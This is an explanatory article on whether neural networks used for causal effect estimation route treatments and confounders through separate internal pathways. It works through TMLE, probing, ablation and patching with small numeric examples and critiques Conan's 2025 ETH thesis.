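# Do neural networks process confounders and treatments through separate pathways, and how could one tell?

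## Treatments, confounders and the networks that estimate effects

Causal inference means using data to estimate how a treatment affects an outcome. The treatment might be a drug, private tutoring or a rise in interest rates. In most data, nobody assigned the treatment at random. For example, doctors gave the drug to patients who seemed to need it, and parents who could afford tutoring paid for it. The factors that led people to the treatment may also have affected the outcome, so the analyst has to separate their effect from the treatment's. Statisticians have long used regression and weighting for this. Neural networks are a newer option, attractive because they can fit complicated relationships among many variables without anyone specifying the form of those relationships in advance.

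The drawback is that a trained network is hard to interpret. The treatment and the background variables go in together, a predicted outcome comes out, and the weights in between are unlabeled. Very little research has directly examined whether the two kinds of input run through different parts of the network, whether those parts can be found, and whether finding them would mean anything causally. The main attempt is Conan's 2025 master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*. There are also a few studies, from 2025 and 2026, of networks pretrained on many simulated tables.

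### Why a plain comparison misleads

Write A for the treatment, which here is 1 for a treated subject and 0 for an untreated one, and Y for the outcome. A confounder, W, is a variable that influences both. Age is one, if doctors prescribe differently to older patients and older patients also recover more slowly. "Covariate" is the looser word, for any measured input other than the treatment, whether or not it is a confounder. (Much of the machine learning literature writes T and X where biostatisticians write A and W.)

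The usual definition of an effect relies on potential outcomes. Each subject has two of them: Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The effect on that subject is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe, because a subject either gets the treatment or doesn't. Analysts therefore settle for the mean over a population, the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

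Predicting Y well is a different task from estimating this quantity. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) gives the example of European regions, where those with more storks tend to have higher birth rates. A model can therefore predict birth rates from stork numbers quite well, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate.

A small invented example puts numbers on the problem. Let W be 0 or 1 with equal chance. Subjects with W = 1 get the treatment with probability 0.8, and subjects with W = 0 get it with probability 0.2. The outcome is Y = 2A + 3W, so the treatment adds exactly 2 for everyone. Among 1,000 subjects one would expect:

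| W | A | Subjects | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

The treated subjects have an average outcome of (400 × 5 + 100 × 2) / 500 = 4.4, and the untreated subjects have an average of (100 × 3 + 400 × 0) / 500 = 0.6. The difference is 3.8, nearly double the true effect. Comparing subjects with the same value of W gives the true effect, which is 5 − 3 = 2 when W = 1 and 2 − 0 = 2 when W = 0.

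Conan writes the excess as a term of its own. When the treatment does the same for everyone,

$$E[Y \mid A=1] - E[Y \mid A=0] = \text{ATE} + \big(E[Y(0) \mid A=1] - E[Y(0) \mid A=0]\big)$$

The bracketed term is the gap the two groups would have shown if nobody had received the treatment. Here it is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, and 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. Random assignment makes the bracketed term zero on average, which is why drug trials randomize.

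Comparing subjects within levels of W works only if W includes every confounder that matters, so that among subjects with the same W, who gets the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. This condition is called ignorability or unconfoundedness. The data can't confirm it, and in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) recommend that subject-matter expertise guide the choice of covariates, though they acknowledge that experts may disagree.

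The other condition that matters a good deal for neural networks is positivity, which requires that every kind of subject have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it, or 0 < P(A = 1 | W) < 1. If everyone with W = 1 had received the treatment, the second row of the table would be missing, and nobody could recover its value of 3 from the other rows without assuming something about how A and W combine. A network would still output a number for A = 0 and W = 1, but it would be an extrapolation with no observation to check it against. Some combinations are missing because they are impossible (*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the example of people born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy), and others are merely rare and happen not to appear in the sample.

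### What the network has to fit

Analysts train networks to estimate two functions. One is the expected outcome given treatment and covariates, Q(A, W) = E[Y | A, W], which is 2A + 3W in the example. The other is the propensity score, g(W) = P(A = 1 | W), which is the probability of being treated given the covariates. In the example, it is 0.8 when W = 1 and 0.2 when W = 0.

The analyst can estimate the average effect from either function. One way is to use Q to predict each subject's outcome twice, once with A set to 1 and once with A set to 0, and average the differences. The other is to use g to weight each treated subject by 1/g(W) and each untreated subject by 1/(1 − g(W)), so that subjects whose treatment status was unlikely given W count for more. In the example, the 100 treated subjects with W = 0 each get a weight of 5, and the 400 with W = 1 each get a weight of 1.25. The weighted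 averages are 3.5 for the treated and 1.5 for the untreated, so the difference is again 2.

The weights become very large when positivity nearly fails. Luque‐Fernandez, Schomaker and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for a binary treatment*, simulated cancer patients whose true probability of treatment was as low as 0.002. A treated patient with that probability would have a weight of 500.

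A less visible weakness of the route through Q is that a network can predict Y well and still get the effect badly wrong. Suppose a crude network gives W no weight and predicts 4.4 for treated subjects and 0.6 for untreated ones. It accounts for about 71% of the variance in Y, which many analysts would be happy with, but it estimates the effect as 3.8. A real network would probably not fail this crudely on such an easy problem. But Li, Mccoy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Targeted Deep Architectures* that the problem is general, because training minimizes prediction error, usually with heavy regularization (penalties and similar devices against overfitting), and this does not necessarily remove the bias in the effect estimate.

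Targeted maximum likelihood estimation, or TMLE, which van der Laan and Rubin introduced in 2006, uses g to repair Q. The analyst fits both functions and then computes for each subject

$$H(A, W) = \frac{A}{g(W)} - \frac{1-A}{1-g(W)}$$

For a continuous outcome, the analyst next regresses the residuals from Q on H to get a single coefficient, ε. The analyst then adds εH to Q and averages the difference between the corrected predictions for A = 1 and A = 0. For the crude network above, with the correct propensity scores, ε is −0.288. H is 6.25 higher for a treated subject than for an untreated one at either level of W, so the correction is −0.288 × 6.25 = −1.8, and the estimate drops from 3.8 to 2.

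This is an example of double robustness, which means that with enough data the estimate converges on the truth if either Q or g is right. Convergence isn't guaranteed when both are wrong, as *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* points out. Li and colleagues build the correction into the network by freezing most of the trained weights and adjusting a small subset, often the last layer.

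Only Q has the treatment among its inputs, so a network that computes g alone has no treatment pathway. The question of separate pathways arises for networks that compute Q, alone or together with g.

### Inside the network

A feed-forward network consists of units arranged in layers that pass numbers in one direction, from input to output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result, z. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit's output is called its activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants in small steps to reduce a measure of error on the data.

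The plainest way to use such a network for effects is to feed A in alongside the covariates as one more input, then flip A after training to get the prediction for the other condition. Koch, Sainburg and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning of Potential Outcomes*, describe this setup and also networks that handle several tasks together. In those, the tasks have a stack of shared layers in common, and each task has its own small output network, called a head, on top. With one head for the outcome and one for the propensity score, training minimizes a combined error

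$$L = L_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{propensity}}$$

where λ sets how much the propensity score matters relative to the outcome. The propensity head has to work from the covariates alone, since a head with access to A could simply copy it. Where exactly A enters is one of the main choices in designing these networks.

A network built by hand for the running example could have two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(A) and h₂ = ReLU(W), and output 2h₁ + 3h₂. It would compute Y exactly, and A and W would clearly have separate pathways. Trained networks are rarely this easy to interpret, and researchers have developed tools for analyzing them. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, though Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that some people reserve the term for work on causal mechanisms inside the network, while others use it for any study of a network's internals.

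A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to read a variable off the network's activations. In the hand-built network, a probe on h₂ recovers W every time. A probe on h₁ gets W right for 80% of subjects, even though h₁ receives only A, because W and A have the same value for 800 of the 1,000. More generally, a confounder influences the treatment, so activations that carry only the treatment will normally contain some information about the confounder too. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a variable, but not whether the network uses that information or which input it came from.

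Ablation means switching off part of a network, typically by setting an activation to zero, to see what changes. In the hand-built network, setting h₂ to zero leaves an output of 2A. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had when the network ran on another input. For a subject with A = 1 and W = 0, the network outputs 2. Replacing h₂ with its value from a subject with W = 1 changes the output to 5, so h₂ accounts for a difference of 3 between those two cases.

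Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort these tools by the claims they support. A probe supports a claim about association, namely that a variable can be decoded from a layer. Ablation and patching support a claim about intervention, namely that changing a part of the network changes the output on the inputs tested. Joshi and colleagues stress that even this does not show that the part is *the* mechanism.

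### Two senses of "causal"

Ablation and patching are causal methods. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat a network's computation as a causal graph, in which inputs cause activations and activations cause outputs. They measure the importance of an activation by its indirect effect, the difference in output between a normal run and a run in which the researcher sets that activation to another value. This is an effect within the network, unlike the average treatment effect, which is the average change in patients' outcomes caused by giving them a drug.

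The effect of a treatment in the world is easy to confuse with the effect of the treatment input on a network's output, partly because the same letters are used for both. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) avoid this confusion by using different symbols for a person's real attribute and the number fed to the algorithm, and by insisting that Y in their analysis is the system's output, not a property of the external world. In the crude network described earlier, changing the treatment input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 3.8. This is an exact causal fact about the network, but the treatment adds 2 to the outcome in the world.

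Even when a network fits the data perfectly, changing one of its inputs can have a different effect from changing the same variable in the world. In a network that computes 2A + 3W exactly, changing the input W from 0 to 1 while holding A fixed raises the output by 3. Changing W in the world would also raise a subject's chance of treatment from 0.2 to 0.8, so the outcome would rise by 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2 on average. The network has no causal arrow from W to A, because somebody supplies both inputs. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) discusses a model that predicts strokes from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. Exercise can change a person's body mass index, but changing the exercise input does not change the body mass index input. Conversely, a model could ignore the exercise input entirely and still give different predictions for people who took up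 exercise, once their body mass index changed.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, set out to find the conditions under which the effect of changing an input indicates that the variable is a direct cause of the outcome. These conditions must include facts about the process that generated the data, which can't be determined from the network's weights. If A had influenced W instead of the reverse, W would be a mediator and the total effect of the treatment would be 3.8, even though the table and the fitted network would be the same.

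## What it means for two pathways to be separate

A pathway is the set of internal parts through which a change in one input reaches the output. Whether A and W have separate pathways depends on what counts as a part. Researchers define parts in several ways, and the same network can have separate pathways under one definition but not under another.

In the strictest sense, the pathways for A and W are separate when they use separate units or separate weights. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) calls a layer modular when each of its neurons depends on at most one source variable.

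A weaker requirement is separate directions. The activations of a layer with two units are a point in a plane, and changing an input moves that point. If changing A moves it in one direction and changing W moves it in another, later layers can distinguish the two changes, even if both affect both units.

One can also define separateness using only the network's output. A and W contribute separately if the output is the sum of a term that depends only on A and a term that depends only on W.

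### Networks with the same output

The hand-built network from the opening section has units h₁ = ReLU(A) and h₂ = ReLU(W) and outputs 2h₁ + 3h₂. Call it the split network. A mixed network can compute the same function with h₁ = ReLU(A + W), h₂ = ReLU(A − W + 1) and output 2.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.5. The activations on all four possible inputs are:

| A | W | Split network (h₁, h₂) | Mixed network (h₁, h₂) | Output of both |
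|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 |

The Jaccard index measures how much the units used by A and W overlap. It is the number of units used by both inputs divided by the number used by at least one. In the split network, A uses only h₁ and W uses only h₂, so the index is 0. In the mixed network, each input uses both units, so the index is 1.

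By this measure, the mixed network has no separation. But changing A from 0 to 1 always moves its activations by (1, 1), and changing W the same way always moves them by (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal (at right angles), so the layer keeps the two inputs distinct, and both can be recovered exactly: A = (h₁ + h₂ − 1)/2 and W = (h₁ − h₂ + 1)/2.

Counting weights gives another figure. In the mixed network, A and W each have two weights of their own leading into the hidden layer, but they share the two weights leading out. Two shared weights out of six make a Jaccard index of 1/3. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) argues for looking at weights because a unit can do little more than pass along signals for several computations, while the weights perform the computations themselves.

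The mixed network is an example of a general method. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze linear networks with one hidden layer, where one can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse without changing the output. (The added constants in the mixed network keep h₂ from going negative, where the ReLU would set it to zero.) They used this freedom to choose a solution in which the hidden activations for a set of items form the outline of an elephant. They also found that robustness to noise in the weights forces the activations to reflect the structure of the task, but low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Good predictions on new patients are therefore weak evidence about how a network handles A and W internally.

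A network can even have separate contributions without separate directions. A network with the single unit h = ReLU(2A + 3W), passed straight to the output, also computes 2A + 3W. Both inputs move the activation along the same line, so a value of h between the four in the table could come from slightly more A or slightly more W. This case may matter in practice, because a theorem of Braun and colleagues implies that in a linear network with a single output, the solution with the smallest weights puts all inputs on one line.

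| Kind of separation | How to test for it | Split | Mixed | One unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Ablate units; compare the sets each input uses | Yes | No | No |
| Directions | Change coordinates, then ablate or patch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contributions | Compare outputs on combinations of inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Methods that use only inputs and outputs can't distinguish these networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's predictions near one input. LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, even if they work differently inside.

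### Tests for separate units and weights

Ablating one unit at a time works well on the split network, where each unit carries only one input. In the mixed network, ablating either unit changes the effects of both inputs. Setting h₁ to zero changes the effect of A from 2 to −0.5 and the effect of W from 3 to 0.5, while setting h₂ to zero makes both effects 2.5.

For larger networks, Csordás and colleagues freeze a trained network's weights and learn a mask that keeps or removes each one, with a penalty that pushes the mask to drop whatever a chosen task doesn't need. In one experiment, a feed-forward network added two pairs of numbers, with separate input and output units for each pair. Removing the weights needed for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair to 20% but left accuracy on the second at 94%. Across their experiments, how much tasks shared weights depended more on whether they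 used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were similar. A treatment and a confounder are an in-between case, since they enter through different inputs but affect the same output.

The Jaccard index is low when one set of weights is much larger than the other, even if the larger set contains the smaller. In another of these experiments, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used all of addition's weights, the index would have been only 1/3.8, or about 0.26. The same would happen with one treatment and thirty covariates if the covariates together used far more of the network. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the overlap by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 when one set contains the other.

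High overlap can also mislead. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares circuits, which are subsets of a language model's parts that are supposed to carry out a task. On one task, an automatically found circuit contained at least 90% of the nodes in one that researchers had found by hand, yet it reproduced 0% of the model's performance. On another task, the automatically found circuit reproduced 51%. A few missing parts, or missing connections between parts, can evidently matter more than all the shared ones.

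The density of connections between two parts is also not enough to show whether they are separate. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) describes networks whose designers could control how strongly two modules were connected. The modules specialized in different sub-tasks only when the connections were extremely sparse.

A confounder is correlated with the treatment, so a search for units that carry information about W would also wrongly pick out h₁ in the split network. Dorrell and colleagues avoid this by measuring the information a neuron carries about one variable given the values of all the others.

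### Tests for separate directions

A researcher can test for separate directions by changing a layer's coordinates, usually with a rotation, and then ablating or patching along the new axes. Geiger and colleagues call the patching version a distributed interchange intervention.

In the mixed network, the input A = 0, W = 0 gives activations (0, 1), and the input A = 1, W = 1 gives (2, 1). Patching h₁ alone from the second run into the first changes the output from 0 to 5, as if both inputs had changed. Patching h₂ alone has no effect. Patching only the component along (1, 1) gives activations (1, 2) and an output of 2, which is correct for A = 1, W = 0, so this patch transfers the treatment without the confounder.

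In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) systematically compared units and directions. They trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their activations back into themselves over time) on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two tasks with nothing in common. In a double dissociation, removing one part of the network impairs the first task and spares the second, while removing another part does the reverse. Their score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with a minimum of 0. For example, intended drops of 0.6 and 0.5 and unintended drops of 0.1 and 0.05 give a score of 0.4.

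| Parts removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh maps its input to the range from −1 to 1. Someone who examined only the units of the tanh networks would have concluded that the tasks were thoroughly mixed. A better search over sets of units raised the score only to 0.08. Still, 0.47 is well below 1, so the separation in these networks is real but partial.

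Allowing directions at any angle makes separation easier to find, so finding it means less. Consider a network with h₁ = ReLU(A + W), h₂ = ReLU(W) and output 2h₁ + h₂, which again computes 2A + 3W. Here A moves the activations by (1, 0) and W by (1, 1), an angle of 45 degrees. No rotation puts the two inputs on separate axes, but a general linear map does, as it would for any two directions that aren't parallel. Saha and colleagues limit how much their maps can stretch the space and evaluate them on held-out data, which guards against the most extreme cases. Linear maps may also be too restrictive, so Geiger and colleagues allow nonlinear changes of coordinates, in case a network stores variables in a form that no linear direction captures.

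Saha et al. and Csordás et al. both separated tasks. The analogous test for two inputs to a single task is to remove part of the network and check whether the output stops responding to the treatment A but still responds to the confounder W.

### When the pathways have to meet

The function that a network computes can itself rule out complete separation. When A is 0 or 1, any function of A and W has the form

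$$f(A, W) = m(W) + A\,t(W)$$

Here m(W) is the prediction without the treatment, and t(W) is the change in the prediction when A goes from 0 to 1. We can write f as the sum of a term in W and a term in A only if t is constant, in which case the contributions can be fully separate. If t varies with W, the inputs interact.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) proved in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* that if two inputs interact in a feed-forward network with an ordinary weighted sum at the output, at least one hidden unit must receive signals from both. Otherwise their pathways would meet only in the final sum, and a sum of separate terms contains no interaction. A hidden unit that receives signals from both inputs usually creates an interaction, but not always. Both units of the mixed network receive A and W, but when A and W are 0 or 1, both ReLUs pass their inputs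 through unchanged, so no interaction arises.

For two binary inputs, the test for an interaction is the mixed difference:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction contrast, a term epidemiologists use for disease risks, is the effect of A when W = 1 minus the effect of A when W = 0. For 2A + 3W, it is (5 − 3) − (2 − 0) = 0. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) explain in *How does this interaction affect me?* that when each input has two values, the contrast is zero exactly when the function is additive, and its size measures the departure from additivity.

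Now suppose that the treatment works better for subjects with W = 1, so that Y = 2A + 3W + 2AW. The four outcomes are 0, 2, 3 and 7, and the mixed difference is 7 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 2. The split network can't produce this, whatever its output weights. Adding one unit, h₃ = ReLU(A + W − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, is enough:

$$f = 2h_1 + 3h_2 + 2h_3$$

A now uses h₁ and h₃, W uses h₂ and h₃, and the Jaccard index is 1/3. The direction in which A moves the activations also depends on W. It is (1, 0, 0) when W = 0 and (1, 0, 1) when W = 1.

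With many covariates or continuous ones, the practical version of the test is to flip the treatment A for each subject and check whether the prediction always changes by the same amount. If the network predicts different benefits for different people, its pathways can't be fully separate. Analysts already make this comparison when they want to know who benefits most from a treatment. The test describes only the network, though. If positivity fails, one of the four predictions may be an extrapolation and the interaction may be an artifact.

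Whether two pathways count as separate also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a network predicts the probability of recovery by computing log-odds of −2 + A + 2W and converting them to a probability at the last step. The mixed difference in the log-odds is 0, but the treatment raises the probability by 0.15 when W = 0 (from 0.12 to 0.27) and by 0.23 when W = 1 (from 0.50 to 0.73). The pathways meet only at the final conversion. This dependence on scale is hard to avoid. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if both variables cause the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

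Once inputs interact, the share that belongs to each input alone is no longer well defined. On inputs of 0 and 1, the function 2A + 3W + 2AW is identical to

$$3A + 4W + 2(A - \tfrac{1}{2})(W - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A has an effect of 2 in the first form and 3 in the second, but the mixed difference is 2 in both. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that such shifts can make two descriptions of the same function appear to contradict each other. The paper resolves this by counting as interaction only the part of the function that no smaller set of inputs can explain, which requires specifying the distribution of the data.

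Treatments often help some people more than others, so it is usually more useful to ask in which layer the pathways meet, and how much of the treatment's effect passes through the parts they share, than to ask whether they are completely separate. In the three-unit network, they meet in h₃, and ablating it lowers the effect of A from 4 to 2 when W = 1 but leaves it at 2 when W = 0. A deeper network with the same mixed difference of 2 could keep the inputs in separate units until just before the output, or mix them from the first layer on.

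## The case that separate pathways form and can be traced

The most optimistic view is that training produces separate pathways without anyone designing them, because the treatment and the confounders contribute to the prediction in different ways. A researcher could then find the pathways by changing one input and following the changes through the network.

There are decent reasons to expect separate pathways. If the treatment adds the same amount for everyone, the network has to fit a sum of a term in A and a term in W, and combining them in one unit doesn't improve the fit. Separation also appeared unplanned in a network that Csordás and colleagues trained to add two pairs of numbers, though the pairs had separate inputs and outputs. A small network is also unusually easy to study, because a researcher can read and overwrite every activation and, with simulated data, knows the true effect.

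If tracing worked, it would be useful because an analyst could do it without knowing the true effect. In the crude network from the opening section, which predicted well but estimated nearly twice the true effect, a trace would have found no pathway from W.

Conan's thesis is the only direct study of the idea. Its networks supply both the outcome model (Q) and the treatment model (g) for TMLE, and one of Conan's advisors was van der Laan, who co-invented the method. In the abstract, Conan describes the pathways as "potentially revealing how confounders and treatments are handled". The conclusion omits "potentially", but the experiments don't support this stronger claim, mainly because of how the network is built.

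### The network and its data

The covariates pass through a stack of shared ReLU layers, which turn W into a list of activations, h(W). Two heads sit on top, each with a single linear layer. The propensity head takes h(W) alone, and the outcome head takes h(W) with A appended. As the appendix describes them, they compute

$$Q(A, W) = c + b \cdot h(W) + \beta A$$

$$g(W) = \sigma\big(d + v \cdot h(W)\big)$$

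Here b and v are lists of weights, β is a single weight, c and d are constants, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. Training minimized a combination of the squared error on Y and the cross-entropy on A (a standard penalty for poor probability estimates), with a balancing parameter of 0.5. Conan trained for 50 passes through the data and held out a fifth of the subjects for testing.

The two simulated data sets each have 10,000 subjects, a binary treatment and a continuous outcome. The first has ten covariates, one of which, W₁, strongly influences both treatment and outcome, and the true average effect is 2.0. The second has six covariates that influence both, but the true effect of the treatment is 0. Conan included the second to check whether pathway analysis would show that the treatment has no direct route to the outcome.

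In the equation for Q, the treatment bypasses the shared layers and reaches the output through β, so its pathway shares no hidden units with any covariate's. Any network with this design has this separation, even before training and whatever the data, because training sets the size of β but can't change the treatment's route to the output.

Flipping A therefore changes the prediction by exactly β for every subject, so this network cannot represent an interaction between the treatment and a covariate. Take the earlier example in which the treatment adds 2 when W = 0 and 4 when W = 1. With treatment probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, β would be 3, which is the correct average effect but not the effect for any individual. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, β would be about 2.53 instead of 3, because least squares gives more weight to groups in which treatment is less predictable. The targeting step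 would then have to correct the difference. The appendix nevertheless labels one version of the model NN_HTE, where HTE is the thesis's abbreviation for heterogeneous treatment effects (effects that differ between people).

The check on the second data set therefore requires only the value of β, not a pathway analysis. This value should be near 0 there and near 2 on the first data set, but the thesis doesn't report it.

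### Reading the confounder off the shared layers

In the first experiment, Conan trained a linear probe on each shared layer to recover W₁ from the activations. The score is R², the share of the variance in W₁ that the probe accounts for.

| Shared layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.689 |

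Conan concludes that the network represents the confounder strongly and linearly, and that it refines and abstracts this representation from layer to layer.

The problem with the high scores is that W₁ is one of the inputs, so a probe on the first layer would probably do well even before any training. If the first-layer units passed on their weighted sums unchanged, any ten of them with random weights would normally be enough to recover all ten covariates exactly. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but a layer of 30 or 100 units has more than enough units to make up for that.

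Probes can also recover information from untrained image networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), the random features of an untrained network cut the test error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that a probe could read an object's color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, and that accuracy then fell through the fully connected layers above it. Conan's shared layers are also fully connected, so even the falling curve might appear in an untrained network.

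The obvious control is to run the same probes on copies of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a formal test. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead fish.) If B is the number of random networks and k is the number on which the probe scores at least as well as on the trained one, the p-value is

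$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

The paper applies the test to BERT, a pretrained language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews scored well above chance on every layer, but their scores were not statistically distinguishable on any layer from the scores on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Conan's thesis has no such control, though it would have taken almost no computing because the networks are small and the random copies need no training. If a trained network failed the test, the probe scores would give no evidence that training had put W₁ in the layers, though W₁ could still be there.

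The decline from 0.95 to 0.69 is hard to interpret for a different reason. Because both heads are linear, they use only two numbers from the last shared layer, the weighted sums b · h(W) and v · h(W). The network can discard everything else about W₁ without making either head's predictions worse. Suppose the treatment and the outcome depend on the covariates only through 2W₁ + W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are uncorrelated and have the same variance. A last layer that carried only this sum would serve both heads perfectly, but a linear probe for W₁ would reach an R² of only 0.8.

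The layer might also have lost information the heads need. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) warns that effect estimates can be biased when a learned representation fails to preserve confounding information. An R² of 0.69 is compatible with either explanation. Better targets for the probe would have been the true propensity score and the true expected outcome without treatment, both of which are available in a simulation.

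A linear probe may also miss information that is still in the layer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests for this by starting with a linear decoder and then measuring how much more of the input larger decoders recover. It repeats this with shuffled targets to measure how much a decoder can fit when the layer contains no information about them.

### Ablating the units that carry the confounder

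Conan notes that a probe shows only what a layer contains, and so went on to ablation. Conan ranked the units in each layer by the size of their coefficients in the W₁ probe, then set either the top 10%, the bottom 10%, or a random 10% to zero and recomputed the TMLE estimate each time. Ablating the top units consistently moved the estimate well away from its baseline, while the other two ablations had much less effect.

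In a finer-grained test, Conan ablated one band of the ranking at a time, and the highest bands again caused the largest shifts. In late layers the shifts came mainly from ablating the top units, while in early layers they were spread more evenly across bands. This fits Conan's finding that a small fraction of the units in late layers accounts for most of the total probe weight. The thesis plots all these shifts but doesn't list their values.

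This is the best evidence in the thesis, because it comes from an intervention and includes a random comparison group. What the shifts mean is less obvious. Ablating shared units can't change β, and before the targeting step β is the entire effect estimate. The final estimate can move only through the correction that TMLE adds:

$$\text{estimate} = \beta + \varepsilon \times \text{average of } \frac{1}{g(W)\,(1 - g(W))}$$

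The running example from the opening section shows the consequences. Suppose a single shared unit carries W, and both heads use it correctly, so that Q = 2A + 3W and g is 0.8 or 0.2. Without the unit, the outcome head computes 2A, and the propensity head gives 0.2 for everyone. One can work out the estimate when either head loses the unit, or both do:

| Heads that lose the unit | Q | g | ε | Estimate |
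|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2A + 3W | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Outcome only | 2A | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Propensity only | 2A + 3W | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2A | 0.2 | 0.424 | 4.65 |

β is 2 in every row. TMLE absorbs the damage to either head alone, as double robustness promises, and the estimate goes wrong only when both heads lose W. Then it goes badly wrong, and ends up further from the truth than the plain comparison of treated and untreated subjects, which gave 3.8.

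So the large shifts in Conan's charts suggest that the top units matter to both heads, as one would expect of units that carry a confounder. (Neither head is perfect in a trained network, so damage to just one would probably still shift the estimate somewhat.) But units that carry some other confounder would behave the same way, and the thesis has no comparison that would distinguish them, such as ablating the top units for a different covariate. An ablation could also shift the estimate a lot just by pushing a few propensity scores close to 0 or 1, where the correction becomes very large. Conan planned to measure how much each head's own error rose, which would have helped with both problems, but gives no figures for it.

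I would also not lean heavily on the ranking.

The size of a probe coefficient depends on the scale of the unit's activations. Halving a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but it doubles the unit's probe coefficient and moves the unit up the list. The random 10% is a fairer comparison group than the bottom 10%, which may include units that are zero for every subject, and ablating those units changes nothing.

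### Tracing from one input at a time

The second and third experiments look for pathways directly. Conan's tracing procedure uses activation patching one layer at a time:

1. Run the network normally and record the activations.
2. Change one input, keep the others fixed, and note which units in the first layer change by more than a threshold.
3. Patch the changed value into each of those units in turn, and note which units in the next layer change by more than the threshold.
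4. Continue up to the heads. If patching a unit changes nothing enough in the next layer, mark it as failed and stop there.

Two scores describe each trace. The sparsity score is the average of 1/width over the layers that the trace reaches, where width is the number of units it activates in that layer. The success score is the fraction of activated units from which the trace continued. A trace that activates 2, 4 and 5 units in three layers has a sparsity score of (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5)/3, or about 0.32. If 8 of those 11 units pass the change on, its success score is about 0.73.

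To compare two traces, Conan computes the Jaccard index of their units, leaving out the inputs and the failed units.

Both scores varied from input to input. Conan identifies inputs 0 and 2 as a high-overlap pair and inputs 2 and 3 as a low-overlap pair, but shows the index only as colors in a heat map. The captions call these pairs "high interaction" and "low interaction", which is misleading because inputs can share units without interacting. In the mixed network of the previous section, A and W used all the same units but did not interact.

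The more serious problem is that neither experiment includes a trace from the treatment, although both have "Treatment vs. Confounder Pathways" in their titles. The treatment isn't an input to the shared layers. The appendix shows six traces, from inputs 0 to 5, and labels them all as confounders, so the heat map compares confounders with other confounders.

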